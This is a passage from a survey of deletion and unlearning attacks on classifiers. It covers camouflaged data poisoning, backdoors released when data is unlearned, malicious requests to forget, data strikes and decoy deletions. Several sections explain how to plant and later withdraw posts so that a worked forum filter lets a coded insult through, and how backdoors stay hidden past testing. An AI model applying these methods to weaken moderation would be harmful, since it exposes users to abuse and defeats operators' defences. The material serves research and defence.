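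Zarei and colleagues suggest that some opponents of vaccination may have changed their minds. They don't report why the tweets disappeared, though, and suspensions would produce the same pattern. Either way, for a model that sorts tweets by their stance on vaccines, the rate of loss depended on the label.

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on the full dataset and again on the surviving tweets. The table includes the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the tweets the model puts in a class belong there) with recall (how many of the tweets in that class it finds).

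| Task | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, survivors | F1, full set | F1, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on vaccines | 69.6 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Misleading information | 75.6 | 76.5 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| What the tweet criticises | 89.2 | 89.9 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| What the tweet supports | 88.8 | 88.5 | 32.8 | 29.4 |

The stance classifier scored higher after losing a quarter of its examples, more likely because the test set changed than because the loss improved the model. Zarei and colleagues split the surviving tweets into new training and test sets, so the two models were tested on different sets of tweets.

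Deleting hard posts from both the training and test data can raise a classifier's measured accuracy even when the classifier gets worse. Suppose a test set has 600 easy posts and 400 hard ones, and the model gets 90% of the easy posts and 60% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 78%. Then half of the hard posts are deleted from both datasets, and the retrained model gets only 89% of the easy posts and 55% of the hard ones right. The operator, testing on the remaining 800 posts, sees accuracy rise 2.5 points to 80.5%. On the original 1,000 posts, it would have fallen 2.6 points to 75.4%.

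It is unknown whether the missing anti-vaccine tweets were harder to classify than the rest. Chance could also explain the rise, since the test sets contained about 1,275 and 930 tweets, and samples that small can easily differ by two points.

The falls on the last two tasks are just as hard to interpret. A tweet can criticise several of 12 possible targets and support several of 11 causes, and each label counts equally in the average F1 score, however rare it is. For example, only 0.7% of the tweets support religious beliefs, so the full test set has about nine of them. Losing data should hurt rare labels most, but a few changed predictions on so few tweets can also move the average noticeably. On the criticism task, accuracy rose while F1 fell, because most tweets don't criticise any given target and a model that keeps predicting "no" is usually right.

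Testing both models on the original test set would have separated the effect of losing training data from the effect of changing the test set. Without that comparison, *Vax-Culture* is good evidence that ordinary deletion changes the mix of classes, but its evidence about how deletion affects a classifier is weak.

### Simulated erasure requests

Simulations let the researcher choose which records to delete. In *Delete My Account*, Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023) examined what would happen if many people used their right to erasure. They found no data on who uses this right, so they made up plausible scenarios.

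Dam and colleagues deleted increasing shares of four datasets, none of which contains text, and trained four kinds of classifier on what was left. The datasets cover the incomes of 30,162 people in a US census, 20,640 records of Californian housing, 1,473 women's choice of contraception, and 830 breast tumours. The deletions were random in some runs, while in others certain records were more likely to be deleted. People earning over $50,000 had twice the usual chance of being deleted from the income data, as did malignant cases in the tumour data.

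Random deletion made the F1 scores fluctuate, most visibly in the two small datasets. Deletion that depended on a record's class did more harm, and the gap widened as more records were deleted, but the extra harm was mostly negligible up to about 20% deletion. Dam and colleagues plot the scores as curves without giving exact figures, so the losses are hard to state more precisely.

The formula for label-dependent deletion suggests why the effect was so mild. If a quarter of the people are high earners and each is twice as likely to leave as anyone else, deleting 20% of the records removes 32% of the high earners and 16% of the others. That would shift scores by only ln(0.68/0.84) = −0.21. A moderator or an attacker can apply a much stronger bias than two to one.

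Feature-dependent deletion had mixed effects. In the income data, a bias towards married people clearly lowered scores, while a bias towards people under 45 made little difference. In the housing data, deleting more of the expensive areas sometimes gave better scores than random deletion. Here too the test data may have changed, because Dam and colleagues describe deleting records from the whole dataset, not just from the training data.

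An older experiment on the same census data targeted the most informative records. Malle, Kieseberg and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to Be Forgotten*, identified the three attribute values that pointed most strongly to a high income and the three that pointed most strongly to a low one. For each value, they deleted between 20% and 100% of the records that had it. Choosing valuable records this way is cruder than using the Shapley values in the previous section, but it needs far less computation.

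Deleting records with capital gains above $2,000 lowered the F1 score steadily. For the other two signs of high income, the score barely fell until most of the records were gone and then dropped sharply, much as the coded insult's weight fell fastest over the last few deletions. Deleting records with signs of low income left the score unchanged or slightly improved it, which surprised Malle and colleagues. One possible reason is that F1, when it measures how well a model finds high earners, doesn't count correctly identified low earners, so deleting the most obvious low earners wouldn't lower the score.

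Both experiments used tables with a few columns, where thousands of records share each value. Text contains many rare words, so a 20% loss that is negligible for census data could still remove every example of an unusual insult.

### When a platform removes its own training examples

Successful moderation can degrade a text classifier, just as an attack can. Filters are trained to recognise abuse using abusive posts, so a platform that takes those posts down may be discarding examples needed to train its next filter.

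When Evans and colleagues tried to download the hate speech dataset in which one user had written nearly all the racist tweets, only 12 of the original 1,970 racist tweets were left. Of the missing tweets, 38 had been deleted and 1,920 belonged to suspended users, so Twitter probably removed almost the whole class by suspending that one person. Like Chaudhry and Lease, Evans and colleagues had to drop the class.

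Even without an attack, good moderation can make a filter miss abusive comments well before a class disappears from its training data. Suppose the forum trains on whatever is still online, and its moderators have removed 80% of the abusive comments and, by mistake, 2% of the acceptable ones. Every score then changes by ln(0.20/0.98) = −1.59. The comment with the coded insult, which used to score +1.35, now scores −0.24 and gets through.

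An operator who knew both removal rates could add the 1.59 back to every score. But that works only if moderators catch all kinds of abuse equally often, and on Twitter they clearly didn't. By Tonneau and colleagues' figures, a filter trained on what remained online after five months would have lost more than half of its scams but, because enforcement against hate speech was lax, only a fifth of its hateful tweets. If a fifth of harmless tweets had also been removed, the scores for scams would have dropped by about 0.61 and those for hate speech by almost nothing.

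The platform itself can most easily avoid losing training data, because it can hide a post from the public and keep a copy for training, as Discord's policy allows. Outside developers bound by X's rules have to delete their copies too, and a researcher who has only a list of ID numbers can't retrieve posts that have already been deleted. In the largest dataset that Evans and colleagues checked, 46% of the tweets were no longer on Twitter, but all of the text was still usable because the dataset's creators had published it in a separate file.

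A small forum that trains only on its live posts has no saved copy of the deleted ones and usually has few other examples. For common abuse, the classifier may partly recover, because as it becomes more lenient it lets through more abuse, which members report and moderators label in time for the next retraining. A coded insult that appears 20 times a year would take much longer to relearn.

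## Planted posts and flaws in unlearning

A planted post is one that somebody submits in order to delete it later. A newcomer to a forum has no old posts worth deleting, but can write some, wait until the forum has trained its classifier on them, and then delete them.

If the newcomer withdraws every planted post and the forum retrains from scratch, the training set is the same as it would have been without the newcomer. The filter is also the same, apart from any randomness in training. An exception would be a forum that had discarded genuine posts as duplicates of the planted ones. To make the filter worse than if they had never joined, the newcomer must either leave something harmful behind or find a forum that uses a faulty shortcut, rather than full retraining, to remove the influence of deleted posts. Researchers have shown that both approaches can work, though mostly on images.

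### Harmful posts and the posts that hide them

Suppose the newcomer wants to get the comment with the coded insult past the Naive Bayes filter. They can't delete the 20 abusive comments that trained the filter to flag the insult, because other people wrote them. Instead they plant six friendly comments that use the word in its ordinary sense, which moderators label acceptable, and 63 comments that use it as an insult, which moderators label abusive.

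| Stage | Abusive comments with the insult | Acceptable comments with the insult | Score of the new comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomer arrives | 20 | 1 | +1.35 |
| After all 69 comments | 83 | 7 | +1.35 |
| After the 63 planted comments leave | 20 | 7 | −0.03 |

The planted comments cancel the effect of the six friendly ones, so the filter treats the insult as it always did. When the newcomer withdraws them and the forum retrains, the friendly comments are still there and the new comment gets through. Every label was correct throughout, and the forum honoured the deletions exactly as it should. (As before, the example ignores the other words in these comments.)

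The six friendly comments would have let the insult through even without the planted ones. The planted comments let the newcomer choose when the filter weakens. Without them, it would weaken at the next retraining, and the operator might notice while testing the new version.

Hiding the six comments takes many posts because the insult is about ten times as common in abusive comments as in acceptable ones, so each friendly comment needs about ten abusive ones to cancel it. The newcomer must also withdraw abusive posts, which operators have the most reason to keep. Making the filter block harmless comments would be easier, because the attacker would withdraw harmless posts and leave the abusive ones.

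Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, introduced this kind of attack as camouflaged data poisoning. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* a small set of harmful examples and *C* a small set of cancelling examples, which they call camouflage. The attacker picks one target and looks for sets that meet two conditions:

- *A*(*D* + *P* + *C*) classifies the target correctly, as *A*(*D*) does.
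- *A*(*D* + *P*) gives the target the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

Di and colleagues worked with images, where an attacker can make changes too small to see. They altered some pictures so that a model trained on them would misclassify the target, then altered others to restore the correct answer. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person checking the pictures would still give them their original labels.

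The cancellation is exact for a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a linear loss. An example *x* with label *y* adds −*y* *f*(*x*) to the total loss, where *f*(*x*) is the model's score, and a copy of *x* with the opposite label adds +*y* *f*(*x*). These terms sum to zero whatever the model's weights are, so training proceeds as if neither example existed. Removing the copy restores the full effect of the original. This method doesn't carry over to more classes or other losses, and a moderator would probably notice two identical posts with opposite labels, so Di and colleagues also developed the version with altered pictures.

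They tested the attack mainly with retraining from scratch, and it worked. It also worked with an approximate unlearning method. Retraining offers no protection because the harm comes from the data that stays, *D* + *P*, and retraining on that data produces the model the attacker wants.

The experiments used three image collections (CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Imagewoof) and no text. Nobody can alter a word by an amount too small to see, so the image method has no direct equivalent for posts. An attacker could instead use words with two meanings, as in the forum example, but that example shows only that the arithmetic works for a very simple filter.

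The attacker in the main experiments also knows the model's architecture and can compute how each example would change its weights, for instance because they have the training data. In an appendix, Di and colleagues examined whether the attack works on a model whose design the attacker doesn't know. Other researchers later found defences against the method Di and colleagues used to make harmful pictures. They reply that the attack doesn't depend on that method, since an attacker could hide any other kind of harmful data in the same way.

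### Backdoors released by a withdrawal

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that a particular signal triggers. A filter with a backdoor might work normally on everything except posts containing an odd phrase, which it would always let through. Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the signal with the label they want. An operator who tests the finished model for backdoors may find it.

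Training examples that cancel a backdoor's effect can hide it until after the model is tested. *UBA-Inf* (2024) describes a backdoor that stays hidden until the operator unlearns those examples. *ReVeil* (2025) aims to do the same without access to the target model, and criticises Di and colleagues' method for requiring full access.

In these attacks, the withdrawal request consists of specially made examples, so an operator might detect the attack by inspecting them. The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) removes that opportunity because every item in its withdrawal request is an unaltered picture with its correct label.

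Their attacker hides a faint signal in some pictures from the target class and some from other classes, leaving all the labels correct. Because the signal appears in several classes, the model learns only a weak link between it and the target class. The attacker then asks the operator to unlearn unaltered pictures from the other classes. This weakens what the model has learned about those classes, including their link to the signal, but the link to the target class survives. The model then tends to put any picture with the signal in the target class.

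Arazzi and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets but not on text. They report that it succeeded over 32% more often than an earlier attack that also withdrew only unaltered data. They also suggest that no defence can fully prevent such an attack. That seems too strong, because the attacker still has to get altered pictures into the training data, where an operator could look for them.

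It is also less clear than in Di and colleagues' case that the attack would still work if the model were retrained from scratch. The altered pictures from the other classes would stay in the training set with their correct labels, so the model would still learn that the signal doesn't belong to one class. The attack seems to rely on unlearning methods that push a model away from whatever resembles the withdrawn data.

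Screening new posts as they arrive may not help either. Many detectors look for training examples that a neural network represents differently from the rest of their class. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) tested several of these detectors on CIFAR-10. Pictures from two standard backdoor attacks stood out clearly, even when there were few of them, but the detectors missed planted pictures that look harmless and damage the model only when the operator unlearns them.

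*How Secure is Forgetting?* tabulates 32 works, 19 of which feature backdoors. In many of those 19, though, unlearning is the defence, because an operator who finds the examples behind a backdoor can try to remove their influence without retraining the model.

### What a shortcut leaves out

In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) measured how much time approximate unlearning saves on text classifiers and how much it lowers their accuracy. They trained logistic regression on three collections of documents, then removed one class, such as all the sports articles. Their method estimates the combined influence of that class from the gradients and curvature of the loss, then corrects the weights in a single step.

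| Collection | Accuracy on other classes, retrained | Accuracy on other classes, shortcut | Same label as retraining for documents of the removed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.7% | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| AG News | 95.7% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| DBpedia | 98.4% | 97.6% | 90.5% |

On DBpedia, the shortcut was about eleven times as fast as retraining, taking 53 seconds instead of 602. It lowered accuracy on the remaining classes by less than one percentage point. But for documents from the removed class, the two models disagreed about one time in ten on which remaining class fitted best. An approximate method can therefore look almost perfect on average and still differ from retraining on the texts most like the deleted ones.

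Goel and Sridhar didn't test an attack. An attacker could do little in their setting, because a request names a class and the operator computes the correction from its own stored documents. The danger is greater when the person making the request supplies the data to be forgotten.

### Requests to forget data that was never there

Suppose a simple filter sets a word's weight to the number of abusive posts containing it minus the number of acceptable posts containing it. The coded insult then has a weight of 20 − 1 = 19. Unlearning an abusive post means subtracting one from the weight of each word in that post, which gives exactly the same weights as retraining without it.

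Now suppose someone asks the forum to forget 25 abusive posts that contain the insult but were never in the training set. If the forum doesn't check, it will subtract 25 from the insult's weight, leaving it at −6, and the insult will count as a sign of good behaviour. Retraining from scratch would give 19 again, because there would be no posts to remove.

That difference makes retraining immune. Retraining computes *A*(*D* − *R*), and removing posts that aren't in *D* leaves *D* unchanged. An approximate method adjusts the finished model according to the content of the request, so anything in the request can change the model.

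Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) exploited this in image classifiers in *Unlearn and Burn*. They attacked gradient ascent, a common unlearning method that reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at the items it should forget. When the request is honest, the model gets worse mostly on those items. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on new pictures was still 87% to 88% after Huang and colleagues unlearned 10 to 100 real training pictures.

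Their attacker starts with real training pictures and changes them slightly. The attacker works out how unlearning each trial version would affect the model's performance on everything else, then adjusts the pictures to lower that performance further. The final pictures look almost the same as the originals. The table shows the average accuracy lost on new pictures, in percentage points, for an attacker who has the model's weights and for one who can only query the model's loss.

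| Items in the request | CIFAR-10, weights known | CIFAR-10, queries only | ImageNet, weights known | ImageNet, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 36 | 35 | 62 |
| 20 | 82 | 25 | 69 | 54 |
| 50 | 81 | 14 | 86 | 50 |
| 100 | 81 | 10 | 88 | 24 |

When the attacker knew the model's weights, accuracy fell as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and 0.4% on ImageNet, which has far more classes. These figures favour the attacker, because Huang and colleagues tried many settings of the attack and counted the most damaging one for each request.

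The results for attacks that use only queries are less consistent. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show accuracy falling by at most 38 points, which would leave about half of the pictures correctly classified. "Queries only" also understates what the attacker needs. The attacker has to learn what the model's loss would be after unlearning each of many trial requests, and a forum that retrains or updates its filter once a month doesn't provide that information.

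Two modified versions of gradient ascent, designed to preserve performance on the remaining data, did no better. With 20 items, the attack still lowered their accuracy on the remaining training pictures by over 93 points. It did nearly as much damage when the attacker prepared for the wrong one of the three versions. It worked less well when the attacker prepared on a different model, lowering accuracy by 48 points on average with 10 items but only 4 with 100. The attack could also target one class, with the other classes losing less than 10 points.

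Huang and colleagues also prove that slightly altered deletion requests can ruin a linear model similar to the word-counting filter. If there are *n* training examples and each item in the request is altered by a distance of at most ε, a number of items proportional to √*n*/ε is enough to make the model misclassify every remaining example. The proof assumes random inputs that follow a bell curve and far more features than examples. Text filters often have many features, but the distribution of word counts is very different from a bell curve.

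All the experiments used images, and Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They tested only gradient ascent and its variants, not other approximate methods such as SCRUB. Deletions carried out with SCRUB did little damage in Cianfarani and Cohen's experiment.

### Checking that a request is genuine

The obvious defence is to reject requests to delete anything that isn't in the training set. This is hard to do for pictures, because an honest user may send a copy that a phone or website has compressed. The operator has to accept small differences, so an attacker can submit a picture with deliberate changes that are just as small.

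Huang and colleagues tried six ways of measuring how far a submitted picture is from the stored original. Four compared short fingerprints of the pictures, one compared how a neural network represents them, and one compared them pixel by pixel. Each rejected a request if the distance was above some limit.

Each check's score was how often it rated a malicious picture as further from the original than an honest user's compressed copy. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the pictures freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, which weakened the attack only slightly, the scores often fell well below 0.5. The checks then usually rated the malicious pictures as closer to the originals than the honest users' copies, so any limit strict enough to stop the attack would also have turned away honest users. The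 neural-network comparison was highly effective when the changes were unrestricted, but it was the worst of the checks when they were small.

Posts on a forum should be much easier to check. A delete button refers to a stored post, so the person who presses it doesn't submit a copy. Even with a written request, the forum can compare the text with the stored post character by character, because text doesn't degrade like a compressed photo. The attack is a more realistic threat to a company that receives examples from outside and no longer has its training data.

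Huang and colleagues propose that an operator that still has the training data use each request only to find the closest stored items, then unlearn those. This keeps altered data out, but it doesn't stop someone from choosing real items that are harmful to unlearn. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training pictures and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. The typical error on the remaining training data was 3.8%, but the worst set raised it to 30.9%. An attacker who searched deliberately might find a worse set.

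They repeated this with exact unlearning, using 500 random sets of each size. Here the choice of set mattered slightly more as the sets grew, because more data was missing, which is the ordinary deletion attack. Ten genuine deletions can ruin a model under gradient ascent because the method overcorrects for them, whereas retraining removes only what those ten items had contributed.

### All at once or one request at a time

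Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, studied both ways of timing malicious requests. In the batch version, which they call static, the attacker can request the deletion of some subset of the training data and submits the whole list at once. Zhao and colleagues avoid trying every possible list by letting each item be partly deleted, with a value between 0 and 1. They gradually improve all the values together, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a model, then delete the items that end up at 0.5 or more.

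For well-behaved losses, they also prove a limit on how far deletions can move the optimal weights θ:

‖θ(*D*) − θ(*D* − *R*)‖ ≤ (2*L*/*M*) × |*R*|/*N*

Here |*R*|/*N* is the share of the training data that is deleted. *L* is an upper limit on how steeply any example's loss can change, and *M* is a minimum curvature, which can come from a penalty on large weights. Doubling the share of deleted posts doubles the limit, and a stronger penalty lowers it. The formula limits how far the weights move, but not how many decisions change.

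The sequential attacker owns no training data but can interfere with other people's requests on the way to the operator. As each request arrives, the attacker looks at the current model and decides whether to tamper with the request, which can't be done later. They might turn a request to delete a post into a request to modify it, so that an altered version stays in the training data. Tampering with every request would attract attention, so the attacker tampers only with the few that matter most. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices in which each action affects the situation that follows.

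Only someone inside the company, or someone who had broken into the system that handles requests, could do this. Such a person probably has simpler ways to damage a filter, but few of them would look as much like routine privacy work.

### Damage that doesn't show up in accuracy

Zhao and colleagues show that deletions can make a model less fair, using COMPAS, a set of criminal records often used to study racial bias. They deleted growing shares of the records of white defendants, the smaller group. The gap between the model's treatment of black and white defendants widened, even though they chose the records at random.

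*Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* uses a search that rewards deletions for increasing unfairness and penalises any loss of performance. To measure unfairness, it calculates the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction, once for people whose true label is positive and once for those whose true label is negative, and averages the two differences. Suppose a filter catches 84% of the abuse in one dialect and 80% in another, and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless posts in the first and 10% in the second. The differences are 4 and 6 points, so the measured unfairness is 5 points.

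The study predicted students' results and measured the gap between men and women. For logistic regression on data from 649 students, the attack widened the gap by about 2.1 times its original size, while random deletions widened it by less than 0.1 times. The model was still about 90% accurate afterwards. The original gap was small, so tripling it may not have made it large.

The attack also worked with several unlearning methods, including an exact one that splits the data and retrains only the affected parts, so better unlearning wouldn't prevent it. All three datasets were tables of student records, with no text.

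An attacker can also target the confidence a model reports. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, looked for deletions that make a model overconfident or underconfident without changing its predicted labels. They measured the result by calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a filter is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the gap for those predictions is 0.20.

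On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error from 0.10 to 0.34, while random deletions left it at 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the attack raised the error from 0.20 to 0.43. Methods that recalibrate a model's confidence reduced the harm, but even the most effective one left the error at 0.21 on CIFAR-10.

Qian and colleagues tested only images, but the same damage would matter to a forum that hides comments scoring above 0.8. If deletions lowered an abusive comment's score from 0.85 to 0.65, the forum would stop hiding it. A test that counts only predicted labels would not detect the change, because a score of 0.65 still means the comment is more likely abusive than not.

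### Making unlearning expensive

The last kind of attack leaves the filter working but makes deletion slow and computationally intensive. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) attacks an unlearning method that guarantees a result nearly indistinguishable from retraining. The method handles most requests with a quick influence-based correction. Each correction may leave a small error, so the operator keeps an upper bound on the total error. Random noise added during the original training hides a total error up to a certain size. When the bound exceeds that size, the operator has to retrain from scratch.

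An attacker can use up this allowance faster by planting examples whose removal changes the weights a lot. Marchant and colleagues slightly altered training examples to produce this effect, then requested their removal one at a time. The table shows how many requests the method handled on average before it had to retrain.

| Data | Ordinary examples | Planted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 72 | 19 |
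| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 39 |
| Motion-sensor readings | 42 | 9 |

Retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction. For the digits 3 and 8, the average request therefore takes about thirteen times as long under attack. The planted examples hardly changed the initial model's accuracy, so testing it wouldn't have revealed them. The attacker didn't need the operator's data. An attack prepared on similar data forced retraining after 7.9 requests on average, compared with 8.2 when it was prepared on the real training set.

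The operator can make the method handle more planted requests between retrainings by adding more noise or a stronger penalty on large weights. With the strongest settings tested, it handled 512, but the model's accuracy on ordinary data was 93%, compared with 95% or 96% with weaker settings.

Marchant and colleagues did not test their attack on text. It works on logistic regression, which many text filters use, but it would matter only to an operator who promises to remove each post from the model promptly. An operator who retrains every month anyway does the same amount of work however many posts have been deleted. Naive Bayes is immune because forgetting a post only means subtracting its words from the counts, which takes no longer for a planted post than for any other post of the same length.

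## When withdrawal is protest or self-protection

The attackers described so far remove posts to damage a classifier, but other people may remove the same posts for other reasons. Suppose the people who wrote 18 abusive comments containing the coded insult delete them. The retrained filter will be the same whether they wanted to clear the way for more abuse, were ashamed of what they wrote, or were protesting because the forum had started selling members' posts to an AI developer.

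Whether a withdrawal is a deletion attack therefore depends on how and why people choose the posts, not on its effect on the filter. The ashamed members aren't attacking anything, although they do as much damage as the saboteurs. The protesters are harder to classify because they could choose their posts in different ways. Deleting everything they have written wouldn't be an attack, since they wouldn't be selecting posts for damage. If they work out which deletions would damage the filter most, they are carrying out a deletion attack even if their complaint is fair, though the term describes only their method and doesn't settle whether using it is wrong.

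### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete data so that a company has less of it to train on. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats strikes as one way of using "data leverage", the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they supply. A group can also use this power by poisoning the data or giving its data to a competitor, and sometimes it only needs to threaten to act.

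Withholding new data is an easier way to strike than deleting old data, which works only if the company then retrains or discards its models. *Data Leverage* calls keeping the old weights "data laundering". There is some precedent for preventing this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against a film recommender, using one million ratings by 6,040 people. Strikers deleted all their ratings but kept using the service. To score the recommender, Vincent and colleagues checked how many of each person's favourites, the films they had rated four or five stars in the test data, it ranked near the top. For someone with ten favourites, they counted how many were among the ten test films it ranked highest for that person.

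With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of the favourites. Ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, lowered that figure by 1.4 percentage points. A strike by a random 30% of users lowered it to 76.7%, erasing about half of the gain from personalisation. When the same share of users left the service altogether, it fell to 53.9%, mainly because all of a departed user's favourites count as missed.

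The effect of the strike also depended on the size of the dataset.

| Benefit of personalisation lost when 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who aren't on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Much of the damage falls on the strikers, because the recommender can no longer predict what they like. A spam filter usually applies the same rule to everyone, so the second row better indicates how a strike would affect it. By that measure, the strike had little effect on the larger system, probably because the remaining users' ratings contained most of the same patterns.

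A 30% strike would also be hard to organise at a large company. At Netflix, it would take about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Surveys cited by Vincent and colleagues found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons, but that doesn't mean that share would join a campaign against one company.

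Strikes by people with similar tastes did more concentrated damage. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, the recommender found 0.27% fewer favourites for the other under-18s and only 0.03% fewer for everyone else. A strike by half of the horror fans had a similar effect on the other horror fans. This didn't work for every group. When half of the artists went on strike, results for the rest improved slightly. These effects are all small, but they resemble the subgroup damage that deletions can do to text classifiers.

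### Altering data instead of withdrawing it

People who want to influence a model can also coordinate changes to the data they submit. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied this on a classifier that reads freelancers' résumés and predicts which of ten computing skills each person has. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 25,000 résumés and tested it on another 4,783.

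In the first version, participants inserted a rare dash-like symbol after every 20 words and changed the résumé's skill label to one they had agreed on. Fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data, were enough to make the model consistently predict that skill for new résumés containing the symbol. In the second version, participants who already had the skill inserted the symbol but didn't change their labels. They had to alter about 10% of the résumés with that skill to get it onto the model's list of predictions, and even then it wasn't reliably the top one.

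The method works because the symbol is rare. Let α be the share of people who take part and ξ the share of ordinary texts that already contain the symbol. Among texts with the symbol, the participants' examples then compete with about (1 − α)ξ from everyone else. For an ideal classifier, Hardt and colleagues prove that the share of texts that get the chosen label once someone adds the symbol is at least

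1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

where Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data favours another label. If one text in 10,000 contains the symbol, participants who make up 0.1% of the population succeed at least 90% of the time.

Deletion can't do this, because it only removes evidence and makes the rest count for more. It can't teach a model a connection that isn't in the remaining data. The numbers also measure different things, since the 125 résumés changed the prediction for any text with the symbol, while each removal set that Yang and colleagues found was for a single text.

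Altering data and withdrawing it become more alike when a group wants the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video. In Hardt and colleagues' method, participants submit the labels that would be most likely if the unwanted feature were unknown. Forum members can get a similar result by deleting every comment that contains the coded insult, including the acceptable one. Altered data can also become withdrawn data, as when an operator detects the altered résumés and removes them from the training set.

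Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because freelancers have a legitimate interest in how a platform describes them. Strikers can make the same defence, but free-riding is a harder problem for them. Suppose *c* is the burden of taking part, *S* is the benefit of success, and γ is the share of that benefit that people who stay out still receive. Joining is worthwhile only if *S* − *c* > γ*S*, or *S* > *c*/(1 − γ). A freelancer who doesn't know the secret symbol gains little from it, so γ is low. If a strike wins better privacy terms, everyone gets them, so γ is close to 1 and almost nobody gains by joining. Strikers therefore need some other motive, such as anger at the company.

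### Mass withdrawals in practice

Meta drew a lot of anger in October 2026 over planned commercial terms that would have required business accounts to let it use content from their connected websites, including for training. According to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026), Meta first moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, then removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. In early November it suspended the update indefinitely, leaving the existing terms in force.

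Artists responded with both kinds of data strike. *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a photographer in Wisconsin who deleted her studio's Facebook pages, most of its Instagram posts and all its links to outside sites. The founder of an artists' group in Oklahoma began deleting all her Meta accounts. She had also called a "Meta blackout" among artists, which withheld new posts for about a week from 30 October but removed nothing that Meta already had.

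For many of these artists, leaving was also self-protection. They feared that Meta would train models to imitate their work, and some had already found AI-made copies for sale. But many depended on Instagram and Facebook to find customers, so leaving put their income at risk, according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026), which relays a CNN report.

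It is hard to say how much the withdrawals contributed to Meta's retreat. A Norwegian court had suspended the terms in a case backed by 180 media companies, and Britain's competition authority had said it would investigate. Some of the deletions came after Meta had already backed down.

Earlier protests involved text. In June 2023, thousands of Reddit communities went private to protest new charges for access to Reddit's data, and some users deleted or overwrote their old comments. In May 2024, the programming site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some users tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages. Moderators restored answers and suspended some of the protesters. Stack Overflow had long published copies of its content under an open licence, so deleting an answer from the site couldn't remove it from copies people had downloaded.

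Nobody appears to have measured how any of these protests affected a model. That would require training the same model with and without the withdrawn posts, which only the company or a developer with a full copy of the posts could do. The protests show that many people will withdraw posts together, often at some loss to themselves.

### Deleting harmless posts to hide damaging ones

People also delete posts to protect themselves from readers, and the deletion can draw attention to what they want to hide. The Twitter account Fallait Pas Supprimer ("Should Not Delete") collected and published deleted tweets by French politicians and by ordinary users. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* that a classifier could pick out the deleted posts people want to hide on a large scale, then tested a way to confuse it.

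The defence relies on volunteers who let a deletion service delete some of their harmless posts whenever it needs decoys. The service plays a game in rounds against an adversary looking for blackmail material.

1. Users delete posts, some of them damaging. The service also deletes the decoys it chose in the previous round.
2. The adversary sees all the deleted posts but not the reasons for them. It pays crowdworkers to label 200 as damaging or harmless, trains a classifier on those and uses it to sort the rest.
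3. The service chooses the next decoys from the volunteers' posts, preferring harmless ones that the adversary's classifier would probably call damaging.

The service is always a step behind, because the adversary can retrain on the new decoys before sorting them.

Whether the decoys work depends on how much the volunteers' posts overlap with the damaging ones. If every damaging post contains a sensitive word and no volunteered post does, a good enough classifier can separate them perfectly, however many decoys the service deletes. At the other extreme, any text that could damage one person could be a harmless post by someone else. One user may regret a tweet containing a swear word, while another is happy to volunteer the same tweet. With enough volunteered posts, the service can then match each damaging post with *k* decoys that look just like it. The adversary then has on average at most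 a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of picking out the damaging post, which is 50% with one decoy and 17% with five.

Only some real posts resemble the ones people volunteer as decoys. Decoys can hide those posts, but not the most sensitive ones, because nobody volunteers anything like them.

Minaei and colleagues played ten rounds with 4,028 deleted tweets. Crowdworkers had judged 1,690 of them damaging. The pool of possible decoys was 100,000 tweets that users had left online. Both sides used BERT. The table shows the approximate F-score (F1) for an adversary that retrained every round.

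| How the service chose decoys | One decoy per damaging post | Two decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 75% | 75% |
| At random | 68% | 65% |
| With its own model, after 200 queries per round | 45% | 42% |
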